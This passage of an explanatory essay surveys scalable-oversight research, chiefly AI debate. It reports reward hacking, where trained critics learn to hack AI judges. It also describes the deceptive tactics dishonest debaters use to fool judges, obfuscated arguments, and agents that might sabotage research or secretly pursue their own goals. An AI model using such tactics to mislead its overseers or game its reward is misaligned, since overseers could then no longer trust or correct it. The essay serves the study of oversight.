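OpenAI planned to give its labelers critic models like CriticGPT, which would have come closer to recursive reward modeling than any of these, but it isn't clear how far the company took the plan.

### What developers have disclosed about debate

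Google DeepMind has made the strongest public commitment to one of the original methods. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, its safety plan from April 2025, covers several forms of amplified oversight but names debate as the main focus of future work. The plan gives the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check. If a second AI system points to a flaw in a few lines, a person can quickly judge whether those lines are a problem.

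The plan gives two reasons for choosing debate. Debate theory lets researchers study some of the problems before superhuman systems exist, and language models are now good enough for experiments. DeepMind's researchers were also more hopeful about using debate to improve the training signal than about controlling how a model generalizes from a poor signal, which weak-to-strong training would require. But they described the whole plan as a research agenda, not an account of how Google trains its models.

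Sixteen months later, the company's debate training was still at the research stage. In their post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues say they plan to continue with tasks that have no clear right answer and to look for ways to stop the critic from hacking the judge.

Geoffrey Irving co-wrote the debate proposal and has since worked at DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. In a 2026 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he said he believes the leading developers have trained models against self-critique as well as verifiable rewards since o1, the reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024. As he described it, a model sees the result of a task and judges it, which works on some tasks that a program can't check but eventually breaks down. He said he didn't know any of this for certain, because he hadn't worked at one of these companies during that period.

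Irving's rough guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind plan to keep future systems safe by combining some version of scalable oversight with close monitoring and character training, which tries to give a model good values in general. Written principles also play a part. By his account, Anthropic's current constitution is mostly explanations and virtues, with a handful of firm rules, while OpenAI relies on many more rules.

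The leading developers' public documents can't contain much detail about how they compute rewards, since one of the inventors of debate has to guess. Safety reports for new models mostly serve a different purpose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about one page on model training and about ten on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

None of the accounts discussed here, from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek, describes a released model trained through debate. A company could be using debate without disclosing it. But the DeepMind team presented its result as a promising direction for research, which suggests that Google was not already using debate regularly.

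### Why the simpler methods won

In Constitutional AI, an AI judge supplied the comparisons and the rest of the training worked as in RLHF, so a team that already used RLHF could adopt the method with little new infrastructure. The method also had an immediate commercial benefit because it made the assistant less harmful without making it evasive. To change what counted as harmful, Anthropic could rewrite a principle and have the model produce new comparisons, without hiring people to relabel the data.

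Grading an answer takes one extra model call, while debate takes at least a critique and a verdict. The two sides in a debate also have to stay evenly matched, which is why DeepMind's researchers limited the length of critiques.

The 2025 plan described much of this difficulty in advance. Debate training is multi-turn reinforcement learning in a game with an enormous range of possible strategies. Judging a debate is also harder than rating responses in RLHF. Human judges can reason well about opposing arguments but have limited patience, and AI judges may need a lot of extra training first.

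Competition also discourages developers from adopting slower methods. Irving thinks the methods that work for alignment may be slower and more expensive than those that don't. He suggested that developers might accept a method that was two to ten times slower during a temporary pause in AI development, but that this would be hard in a race. Nobody knows whether debate would be that much slower in a leading developer's largest model, and a developer could reasonably decide not to test this while a single grader seemed good enough.

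Human judges were also good enough for many tasks. Contractors could tell whether an assistant had been rude or had helped someone commit a crime, and mathematicians could score competition proofs. According to DeepMind's plan, developers don't need amplified oversight when people can cheaply demonstrate the right behavior or a program can check it, and RLHF handles simple tasks quite well. Debate is most useful when ordinary judges fail, so developers had little reason to use it while ordinary judges could assess most of what their products did.

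#### Competition from verifiable rewards

Mathematics and programming might have been the first subjects to need better judges, because models were improving quickly and their work was becoming hard to follow. Verifiable rewards removed much of that need. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had the same architecture as the company's earlier V3, as Raschka explains in *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2*, but its training focused on answers that a program could check. Debate had no gains comparable to those Shao and colleagues report for this kind of training, from poor to near-perfect results in some mathematics competitions within a year.

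Developers then created more tasks that a program could check. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on more than 85,000 tasks for agents. For about 25,000 programming tasks, it collected reported bugs from public software projects, along with the fixes and tests. It kept a task only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and didn't break any others. The model could try to fix the bug, and the tests would show whether it had succeeded.

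For other tasks, an AI agent created both the problem and the program that checks the answer. In one, the model has to plan a three-day trip without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction, and the budget for meals on the second day depends on the price of the hotel. A plan that meets every condition is hard to find but easy to check. No person or AI judge scores the plan, so a persuasive but wrong answer earns nothing. This kind of program can't check whether anyone would enjoy the trip, though, or whether a report on water mains gives sound advice.

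Irving expects developers to keep expanding from tasks they can check to tasks they can't, mainly by collecting more and better data. He thinks progress on the less checkable tasks lags, but probably not by years. If he is right, models could become very capable at these tasks before anyone has a trustworthy way to supervise them.

A single AI judge is unlikely to be enough for that. In every setup that Kenton and colleagues tried, a model trained only on an AI judge's verdicts learned to hack the judge. They suspect that this will happen with any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, given enough optimization and nothing else to prevent it. DeepSeek's team instead retrained its verifier on the new proofs that were hardest to judge. This worked while mathematicians could confirm that the automatic labels were right.

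## Is progress slow because the problem is hard?

The best evidence that scalable oversight is hard comes from debate experiments that OpenAI researchers ran with people in 2019 and 2020. When no expert can confirm a judge's verdict, debate relies on the opponent to expose any flaw, so that a developer has a reason to believe the verdict. In the experiments, honest debaters sometimes knew that an argument was wrong but couldn't say where.

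### Debates about physics

Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired at OpenAI, ran the experiments with Paul Christiano and others. Two people who knew the answer to a physics puzzle argued in front of a judge who didn't. One defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a wrong one. Most of the puzzles came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short questions that take careful thought but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same.)

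In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues first used crowd workers as judges, who rushed through the task. The team then switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters, but debate still didn't work reliably, even when a judge spent about an hour on it. They concluded that they needed better rules. They reasoned that if honesty has a built-in advantage, the honest side should win almost every time, so they set a target of more than 90% correct verdicts with at most ten minutes per judgment. Whenever the honest side lost, they looked for the trick that had beaten it, changed the rules to stop it, and tried again.

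| What the dishonest debater did | How the team changed the rules |
|---|---|
| Dodged questions and steered the debate away from weak points | Each side lists separate claims, and the next round covers only one disputed claim |
| Used vague wording, then later chose whichever meaning was convenient | The opponent can question a copy of the debater, saved at the moment of the statement |
| Made true statements that together gave a false impression | The next round can be about whether the statements really support the answer |
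| Returned to the same question again and again | Choosing the next topic costs points |
| Claimed to be more certain than the evidence allowed | Debaters score points for accurate probabilities instead of for winning |

The last trick works because an overconfident estimate usually seems more accurate than a calibrated one. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the liar puts it at 99.99%, the liar will seem more accurate 98% of the time. Under the new rule, the liar's losses in the remaining 2% of cases outweigh the gains in the other 98%.

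The team called questioning a saved copy of a debater cross-examination. The copy has no information about which meaning the debater will need later, so a vague statement soon leads to contradictory answers. Cross-examination is easy with an AI model but awkward with a person, so the researchers imitated it by questioning a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. With this rule, perfect debaters could in theory settle more problems than those in PSPACE, the class covered by the 2018 proposal, including some whose solutions are exponentially long.

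By the end of 2020, the team had a countermeasure for every trick in the table. Barnes and Christiano then reported in *Debate update* (2020) that they had found a new trick that they couldn't stop.

### An error that neither side can find

In the obfuscated argument problem, a dishonest debater builds a long argument for a false conclusion without knowing which step is wrong. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, and therefore that some step is wrong, but can't tell which one.

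Formal logic shows how to build such an argument. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks another statement, A, that has a 50% chance of being true and that neither she nor Bob can settle. Then she makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Together these prove F. Since F is false, exactly one of them must be wrong. The first is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true. Bob knows this, but he can only guess which one is wrong.

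If Bob challenges the first claim, Alice picks a new unsettled statement, B. She says that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. If A is true, both claims are true. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, and Bob again has to guess which. She can defend the second of her original claims in the same way. After ten rounds of splitting, the argument has 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false. After twenty rounds, it has more than a million.

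In the debate about the town budget, Bob won because he could add up each half to see which of Alice's two figures was false. Here he has to guess at every split, so his chance of reaching the false claim after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. Otherwise the debate ends at a true claim, and the judge checks it, finds nothing wrong and sides with Alice.

Bob can protest that there is an error somewhere. Alice will reply that he could point to it if there were one, and the rules favor her because a claim that nobody can fault counts as correct. Changing the rules so that Bob can win by saying an argument is too long to trust would let a dishonest Bob defeat any long argument, even one that was entirely correct.

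The judge can't settle the matter by spot checks either. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and the judge thinks it equally likely that all of them are right or that exactly one is wrong. If she checks 20 steps at random, she has only a 2% chance of finding the error. If all 20 are correct, her estimate of the probability that the argument is flawed falls only from 50% to about 49.5%. Spot checks work better on arguments that can survive a few mistakes. If the conclusion fails only when at least 100 steps are wrong, 20 random checks of a failed argument will find a wrong step at least 88% of the time.

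#### Why more computing power may not help

The 2018 theorem did not allow for this trick because it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could examine every step. Barnes and Christiano point out that Irving and others had already worried about debates in which perfect play takes too much computation. The experiments showed that people could create such situations often, in ordinary language, and without looking suspicious.

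Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two large primes. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She picks a number X and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. Bob can prove with a quick standard test that the number isn't prime, so he knows that Alice is wrong somewhere. But if he could always tell which half of her argument to challenge, he could keep narrowing the range until he found a factor. Much of the world's encryption has relied on the difficulty of finding such factors.

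A judge could learn to distrust this argument, because Bob's proof is much easier to check than Alice's. The physics arguments had no such difference to notice. To construct an argument like these, a debater picks a subclaim that sounds like something an honest person would say, and that is probably true if the answer is right but has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater assumes the subclaim is true, uses it to support the answer, and repeats the process. Before long, the debater is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

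Honest arguments in the physics debates were similar. In two debates that the team wrote out, about 30 claims filled less than half of the tree, and the two sides hardly disagreed about any single claim. On many claims, a judge had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect. If a conclusion depends on 30 claims that are each 99% likely to be right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only about 74%.

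An expert may sense that an argument has gone wrong because similar approaches to other problems turned out messy. That is often good evidence, but the expert can't break it into steps that a layperson could check. Barnes and Christiano suspect that many important decisions depend on this kind of knowledge. They concluded that a judge can rely only on arguments that the debaters could verify with the computing power they have. This conclusion is much weaker than what the 2018 theorem promised. A debater that can go through the whole argument could instead write it out and let another model check each step.

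Amplification has a similar weakness. The person may split a question into parts that the model can't answer, according to a reply below the *Debate update* post. People can't always tell such a split from a good one without unpacking the whole tree of smaller questions. Irving told 80,000 Hours that every scalable oversight method, including Constitutional AI, may run into this once people can no longer supervise reliably.

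### Theoretical replies

The doubly-efficient debate that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2023 is a partial answer, because it keeps the honest side's work manageable. For the budget, Alice would have to write out all 4,096 amounts, so Bob could see every step. He could check each amount against its document and point to line 2,731 without guessing. The councillor would still open only one contract.

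The drawback is that someone must be able to write the whole argument in steps a person can judge. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), this may be impossible even when the AI system's own reasoning is short. A forecast a model produces in a second might take billions of steps to justify to a layperson. The debaters would then have to use the model's short reasoning as a guide and explore only a small part of the full argument, but the natural ways of doing this bring back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

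#### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025, the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate, a game that tries to avoid this. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only has to state how likely each one is to be true, not find the false one. Alice then picks the claim for which she thinks his estimate is furthest off, and the game repeats with that claim until it reaches one the judge can check.

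Suppose Alice presents 1,000 steps and Bob knows only that some of them may be wrong. He can put each step at 99.9%. Alice gains almost nothing by showing that one of them is true, since he has already said that it almost certainly is. But his small doubts add up. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are right is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Her conclusion is therefore far from proved, and Bob has defended himself without locating the error.

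But he can do the same to an honest Alice whose 1,000 steps are all correct. The guarantee for honest provers therefore depends on a condition called stability, which Guan and Hou summarize as requiring that small changes in the estimates for the smaller claims not greatly change the verdict on the main one. A claim that the town's mains are leaking is stable if hundreds of separate meter readings support it and the evidence would still be sufficient without a few dozen of them. A long mathematical proof is usually unstable because one bad step can invalidate it.

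The new game keeps a liar from winning with an obfuscated argument, but an honest debater can still lose with a correct but fragile argument. Whether this is good enough depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, and nobody has measured that. Irving also requires A-provability, which means Alice must know how to correctly answer the claims that come up. He notes that without this requirement, mathematicians could rewrite a problem so that it always had plenty of independent evidence, but no real debater could supply that evidence.

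#### How much the judge has to read

Human attention may be one of the smaller obstacles. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of a debate that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. It shows that for every problem debate can settle in principle, this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Similarly, doubling the number of lines in the budget debate would have added just one round. But the result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, so it doesn't cover cases where a debater can't find the flaw.

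#### Attempts with real models

Guan and Hou's small models mostly failed to learn the prover-estimator game. The training setup may explain why Bob, the estimator, kept answering close to 50%. His loss on each claim was the squared difference between his estimate and the truth, scored as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. An estimate of 0.5 always gives a loss of 0.25, while a confident mistake can give a loss of up to 1, so a model that can't tell true claims from false ones does best by staying near 0.5.

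Bob trained in every round and Alice in every fifth, using verdicts from a much stronger model, either GPT-5 mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash. Even with nearly correct answers to learn from, Bob didn't become a useful estimator. The theory assumes that each player finds close to the best reply to the other, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. But the prover couldn't split claims sensibly, let alone hide an error in a clever split, so the experiment didn't test obfuscated arguments.

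Larger models haven't reached that point either. Irving says today's models can keep up an adversarial exchange for only a couple of turns before their accuracy declines, while people can argue for hours and make dozens of points. The ten-round argument about F would be too long for these models.

### When the overseer is much weaker

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues measured how an overseer's chance of success falls as the system it oversees becomes more capable. They treated oversight as a contest and rated the players on chess's Elo scale, on which a player 400 points below the opponent can expect to score about 9%.

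A model's general ability doesn't translate directly into skill at a particular kind of oversight. Engels and colleagues described the relationship with a line that stays flat while the model is too weak to do the task, then rises, then flattens again once extra ability no longer helps. They fitted one such line to models acting as overseers and another to models trying to deceive the overseers.

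They then calculated what would happen if developers built up oversight in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a somewhat stronger one, which would become the trusted model for the next stage. More stages make each gap smaller but add another chance of failure. For example, five stages that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 59% of the time. With the best number of stages and a total gap of 400 points, the estimated success rates were:

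| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding hidden enemies | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fell further for wider gaps. These numbers are discouraging for anyone who hopes to supervise a superhuman system through a chain of weaker ones, though debate did much better than the other games. The estimates apply to particular models playing particular games, not to oversight in general, and better rules or an overseer trained for the job would change them. They also assume that the same trends hold for models stronger than any in the experiment.

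### What has to hold besides a good game

Even a perfect solution to obfuscated arguments would leave a lot to do. The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets out what else a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, of the kind that engineers write for aircraft or nuclear plants. The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate to be honest. It then has to establish several things:

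- Training has explored enough strategies. If the agent has a dishonest strategy that it never tried during training, no verdict has ever discouraged it from using that strategy.
- The game rewards honesty, which requires a solution to obfuscated arguments.
- The people who judge the final claims are right often enough, and their mistakes don't follow a pattern that a debater could exploit.
- The agent stays honest after training. The sketch relies on continuing to train it while it works.
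- The company can tolerate some errors. An agent that is honest nearly all the time might be acceptable where one false result does limited damage, but not where a single lie would be a catastrophe.

The condition on human judges is harder to meet than it sounds. Adding judges helps if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, even with a hundred judges. Shared blind spots are especially harmful in training, because a debater that finds one can exploit it in every debate, much as the critics learned to hack AI judges.

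Several of these conditions apply to any training method. A developer using RLHF also needs training to explore enough and the model to stay honest afterwards. The sketch is partly a list of unsolved problems in AI training generally, so it would be unfair to count all of them against debate.

### How hard researchers think it is

Irving is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new research organization he co-founded. He told 80,000 Hours that, even in a simplified mathematical setting, nobody can currently prove that scalable oversight would work for a superintelligent model: "None of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale." He compares training against a fixed judge to practicing Go against a weak opponent. A program that trains only to beat that opponent picks up bad habits and loses to a strong one.

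He still thinks the problem is worth attacking. Researchers could find out, in small experiments or on paper, which methods still work when they meet a given obstacle, then recommend those to developers. He hopes that oversight won't have to be perfect. If a nearly honest model helps to supervise its own training, each round might bring it closer to honesty rather than further from it. He doesn't know whether this would happen, and says that hoping for it is not the same as thinking it very likely.

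Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI could destroy humanity, is much more pessimistic. In August 2026, he and Irving debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. They began by taking turns stating beliefs, and the listener raised a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, the task of aligning AI systems far more capable than people, to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. The *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that Irving signaled strong disagreement.

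Yudkowsky's statement is as much about institutions as about the technical problem. A more careful civilization with more time might succeed where present companies and governments can't. Progress would be slow if he is right, but it would also be slow if the problem were only moderately hard and few people had worked on it.

Christiano, who helped invent both amplification and debate, estimated in a November 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that, at the current pace, there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year at closer to 10% than 1%. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help with the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

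Trying several approaches might still give good odds of success. If three independent methods each had a 30% chance of working, there would be a 66% chance that at least one works. But the methods may not be independent, because obfuscated arguments could defeat several of them at once.

#### Leaving the rest to AI researchers

Christiano's remaining hope is that AI systems will work out a solution themselves as they become more capable. Leike argued similarly in "Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach" that people only need an AI system good enough at alignment research, and trustworthy enough, to continue the work, rather than a solution for every future system. On this view, debate could be sufficient despite its gaps if it kept the first AI systems that do alignment research honest.

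Critics of this plan say that an AI system no smarter than people couldn't solve the problem, and that one smart enough to solve it would be too dangerous to trust until the problem was solved. Supporters reply that the work doesn't require a system smarter than every human genius. They say many copies of an agent that could reliably complete research projects of about a year might be enough.

The safety case sketch covers nearly this situation, and it suggests that both sides have a point. Research can usually tolerate errors, because other researchers can repeat an experiment and a single false result rarely causes a disaster. But the most important results would be about whether an oversight method works on systems that nobody can check. An AI doing this research could give a wrong answer in good faith, supported by an argument whose flaw neither it nor its reviewers could find. Imperfect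 oversight is probably enough for handing over to AI the parts of alignment research that people can test, but it is much less clear whether it is enough for the rest.

### Difficulty or lack of trying

The logical construction and the RSA example are evidence that the problem is hard. An honest debater with limited computing power can know that an argument is false without being able to find the error, and more effort won't change that. Any method that relies on such a debater to expose every lie will fail on some questions. The answers theorists have found since 2020 support this, because each limits which arguments count. Doubly-efficient debate needs an argument short enough to write out, and prover-estimator debate needs one that still holds despite small mistakes.

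How often this happens in practice is much less certain. The evidence from people comes from a small group of debaters arguing about physics. A commenter on the post asked whether other experts could find the flaws in their arguments, and was told that the team hadn't tested this systematically and would be excited to see someone do so. Irving says experiments on scalable oversight since then have been too underpowered to detect the problem. He wants more debates between people, and collections of questions designed to provoke obfuscated arguments. In the 2026 interview, he admitted that he hadn't fully understood the problem until a couple of years earlier.

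Later trials that report no obfuscated arguments are weak evidence that debate is safe from them. Most of these trials used short questions that a single quote or a failing test could settle, so debaters had no way to hide an error.

The judge hacking that appeared in training shows that a naive version of debate won't work. But a word limit overcame the problem in DeepMind's experiment, so it isn't a fundamental obstacle, at least for mathematics problems and models of that size.

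The difficulty of the problem explains well why nobody can promise that these methods will work on superhuman systems, but it explains less well why developers hadn't used them on the systems they already had. Nobody could promise that RLHF would work on superhuman systems either, and developers adopted it because they could see it improving their models. A debate method that visibly improved models could also have reached production, even with the obfuscated arguments problem unsolved.

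## Is progress slow because there were no good tests?

RLHF spread because developers could see it working. AI research moves quickly when it has a number to improve. A team trains a model, scores it on a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with known answers), changes something and tries again. Scalable oversight is meant for tasks where nobody has the answers, so its researchers have nothing to score against. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a 2024 talk about NYU's trials and what should follow them, Michael said that researchers want to know they are doing better on tasks where they don't know what doing better would mean. The review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) traces this difficulty to the definition of scalable oversight. People struggle to evaluate the tasks that need it, so they also struggle to verify that a method has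 worked. Bowman and colleagues also noted in 2022 that AI systems with broadly superhuman abilities did not yet exist to experiment on.

Experiments therefore use stand-in tasks, where the researchers know the answers and the supervisor doesn't. In DeepMind's debate experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept the answers out of training to imitate the real situation, because a developer who had the answers would train on them directly. Tasks with easily obtained answers are thus useful for testing oversight, even though developers have little need for oversight on them.

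### Problems with the stand-ins

#### Tasks that models outgrow

A benchmark can hardly test oversight once it is saturated, meaning that models get nearly everything right. If a model answers 97% of 200 questions correctly, a judge has only six wrong answers to catch.

Elasky and colleagues surveyed benchmarks for their 2026 trials and found that most were either saturated or full of unreliable labels. They picked the hardest ones they could find that a program could check. For programming, they chose a collection with improved test cases, so that fewer wrong programs would count as correct. Their strongest debater on these problems could still solve 74% of them by itself. The visual puzzles left more room for improvement, since Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, only 12.5%.

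Kenton and colleagues likewise trained on math problems that their model had not yet learned to solve. Such problems are useful only until newer models can solve them.

#### Hidden text in place of missing skill

In most early debate trials, the debaters' advantage over the judge was that they could read a story the judge couldn't see. Kenton and colleagues called this an artificial limit in 2024, because superhuman AI systems will probably also differ from people in reasoning, creativity and knowledge. When nothing was hidden from the judge in their trials, debate had little or no advantage over a judge working alone.

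*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used expert-level questions and a judge weaker than the advisers, with no hidden text. The judge was right 49.2% of the time after an ordinary debate, and 62.1% of the time when the two advisers, who started with different answers, tried to resolve their disagreement. Each adviser looked for the premise or step that divided them and could then adopt the other's answer.

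The experiment assumes that the advisers follow instructions and reason reliably, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that dishonest advisers could defeat either method. Debate exists largely to cope with dishonest advisers, so the experiment is a better test of a gap in skill than of oversight.

#### Baselines that keep changing

How good debate looks depends partly on what researchers compare it with and how they score it:

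| Study | Year | Alternative to debate | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | 2022 | The same quotes without arguments | Judge's accuracy |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | 2023 | A consultant who has to defend the wrong answer half the time | Judge's accuracy |
| Kenton and colleagues | 2024 | The same kind of consultant, a consultant who chooses an answer, and the judge alone | Judge's accuracy |
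| Elasky and colleagues | 2026 | A model defending its own solution | Macro-F1 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 2026 | Advisers who may change their minds | Judge's accuracy |
| Kenton and colleagues | 2026 | Training with a judge who sees only the solution | The trained model's accuracy and the judge's MCC |

Nobody can tell from these figures whether debate methods have improved since 2022. Elasky and colleagues didn't try to fully reconcile their results with earlier ones, because the methods, tasks and judges all differed. They did drop the consultant who has to lie, a baseline that Kenton and colleagues had called weak two years earlier.

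#### Verdicts without training pressure

In his 2024 talk, Michael pointed out that debate trials had produced more accurate supervisors, but the goal is more accurate models. The DeepMind trials that year used about five million model calls but trained no debaters. Kenton and colleagues thought it sensible to first check whether debate helps a judge at all, but noted that the theory predicts accurate supervision only once training has converged. The training experiments of 2026 filled this gap and showed that a critic can learn to hack the judge, which the earlier trials couldn't have revealed.

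### A proposal for a common benchmark

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, proposed a single test for every method. They argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure. Their example is an imaginary method called OpenTrust, which involves no oversight: an AI model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. OpenTrust would look more accurate than many real oversight methods because current models are mostly truthful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, chose the correct answer to more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems.

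Their alternative measures how much a model gains by telling the truth. Researchers run a method twice on the same question, with the model arguing for the true answer in one run and the false answer in the other. Let p₁ be the probability that the judge gives the true answer in the first run, and p₂ the probability that the judge gives the false answer in the second. The agent score difference is

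ASD = log p₁ − log p₂.

If the judge believes an honest model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. If the judge believes every consultant with probability 0.9, the ASD is 0, no matter how accurate the judge is when the consultants are honest. Training a model on that judge's verdicts would not reward honesty over lying.

The team tried this on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Stronger models did the arguing, some of them with a calculator that the judge lacked. The scores below use a variant of the measure that works out to 2(p₁ − p₂), so the maximum is 2:

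| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument for one answer, as a stand-in for RLHF | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Consultancy did much worse than the judge working alone, perhaps because the conversation gave the consultant more chances to manipulate the judge. Debate did best, but only modestly better than the judge alone, and strong models already make few mistakes on problems this easy. The test also relies on models that lie when told to, so it works only if they lie about as well as a truly deceptive model would. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues add that an average can hide rare disasters, and suggest also looking at a method's worst scores.

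Few researchers seem to have adopted the benchmark. The 2026 studies by Elasky, Jiang, Kenton and their colleagues all use other measures. *Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions a critique of consultancy and a metric like these, but its own experiments let the adviser choose which answer to defend. The Elo ratings in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* are another attempt at a common scale.

The choice of measure matters for a method like disagreement resolution. Jiang and colleagues assume that the judge nearly always accepts an answer both advisers agree on. When the advisers usually reach agreement, the judge's accuracy mostly reflects whether they are right, much as it would under OpenTrust. A high score with honest advisers doesn't show what would happen if both told the same lie.

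### Oversight as a question of cost

Researchers don't need a ready-made answer key if people can work out the answers slowly. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris judges methods by how much oversight they give for their cost. He argues that a developer will have to decide how much to spend on overseeing each action, and that this budget determines which flaws go unnoticed.

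Suppose a developer has $1 million for judgments, at $100 an hour. If training takes 100,000 judgments, a reviewer can spend six minutes on each. If a more capable model can learn from 1,000, a reviewer can spend ten hours on each and catch flaws that nobody would find in six minutes. Shlegeris thinks people often neglect this second possibility. His argument gives researchers several things to measure:

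- how many judgments a model needs as it becomes more capable
- whether a fixed budget goes further on many quick judgments or a few careful ones
- how much better people get at oversight with more time and money, for example when they look for backdoors in code
- how long judgments take to arrive, since slow ones can hold up AI agents and make training less effective

None of these measurements requires a superhuman model. Shlegeris suggests that researchers imagine a future in which they can still make a few judgments themselves, slowly and at great expense.

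*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* shows that even a partial answer key can be enough to estimate accuracy. Suppose a patient has one of four illnesses, and a specialist chosen at random correctly rules out one of the three wrong ones. The specialist will catch a wrong diagnosis a third of the time. If specialists rule out 10% of a model's diagnoses, about 30% of its diagnoses are probably wrong, although nobody has worked out the right ones.

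A commenter on Shlegeris's essay agrees that oversight is a matter of degree and cites doubly-efficient debate as the purest case. The commenter also points to obfuscated arguments as a difficulty beyond the resources oversight requires. When neither debater can find the flaw in an argument, giving the judge more time is unlikely to help.

### Research with a score to improve

Anthropic's automated researchers show how fast alignment research can go when methods can be scored. For each of ten measurable faults in models, such as deception, Chen and colleagues had five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour, got a score and tried again.

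Each benchmark measured what share of the gap to perfect behavior a method had closed, and the method's score was the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed half the gap on one benchmark and none on another scored 0, so the agents had to improve on all of them.

The agents reduced all ten faults. Experienced human researchers had submitted ideas for seven of them, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison. The people had up to eight hours but couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But this difference in conditions illustrates the value of finding out quickly whether an idea works.

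In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Chen and colleagues report that Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours and brought the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version.

Chen and colleagues distinguish scalable oversight, which they consider hard to supervise, from faults that are easier to supervise. But researchers have had a way to score methods for a closely related problem, weak-to-strong generalization, since 2023. Anthropic's agents used that score to find much better methods within days. The gain disappeared when researchers tried one of those methods on Claude Sonnet 4, so finding methods quickly doesn't guarantee that they will work on the real problem.

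### When the research is hard to check

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment researchers often have no known correct answers to check their conclusions against. Their argument concerns tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how far a result from a stand-in for superhuman AI applies to superhuman AI itself.

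Capabilities researchers can usually measure what they want to improve. Alignment researchers can't safely release a powerful model to see whether it does serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect signs. The essay *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes this as a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is to collect.

Combining indirect signs is also hard. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Ten studies, each with a 50% chance of exposing such a model, find nothing wrong. If the studies are independent, that probability falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and would have missed the problem, it is still about 9%. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods can't yet handle this kind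 of overlapping evidence. Debate, for example, splits a claim into steps that follow logically from one another.

They also worry that AI agents will produce research with errors that people are especially unlikely to catch, because training rewards agents for work that looks right to reviewers. Other sciences can often correct such errors later. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an ether carried light, and the field abandoned the idea after experiments and the theory of relativity. In alignment, a developer might release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

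Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more optimistic about empirical alignment research, because he thinks much of it looks like normal science, which people have been fairly good at evaluating. Debate training partly fits this description. Another team can train debaters on mathematics problems and see whether accuracy rises, but it can't check in the same way what the result means for answers nobody can verify.

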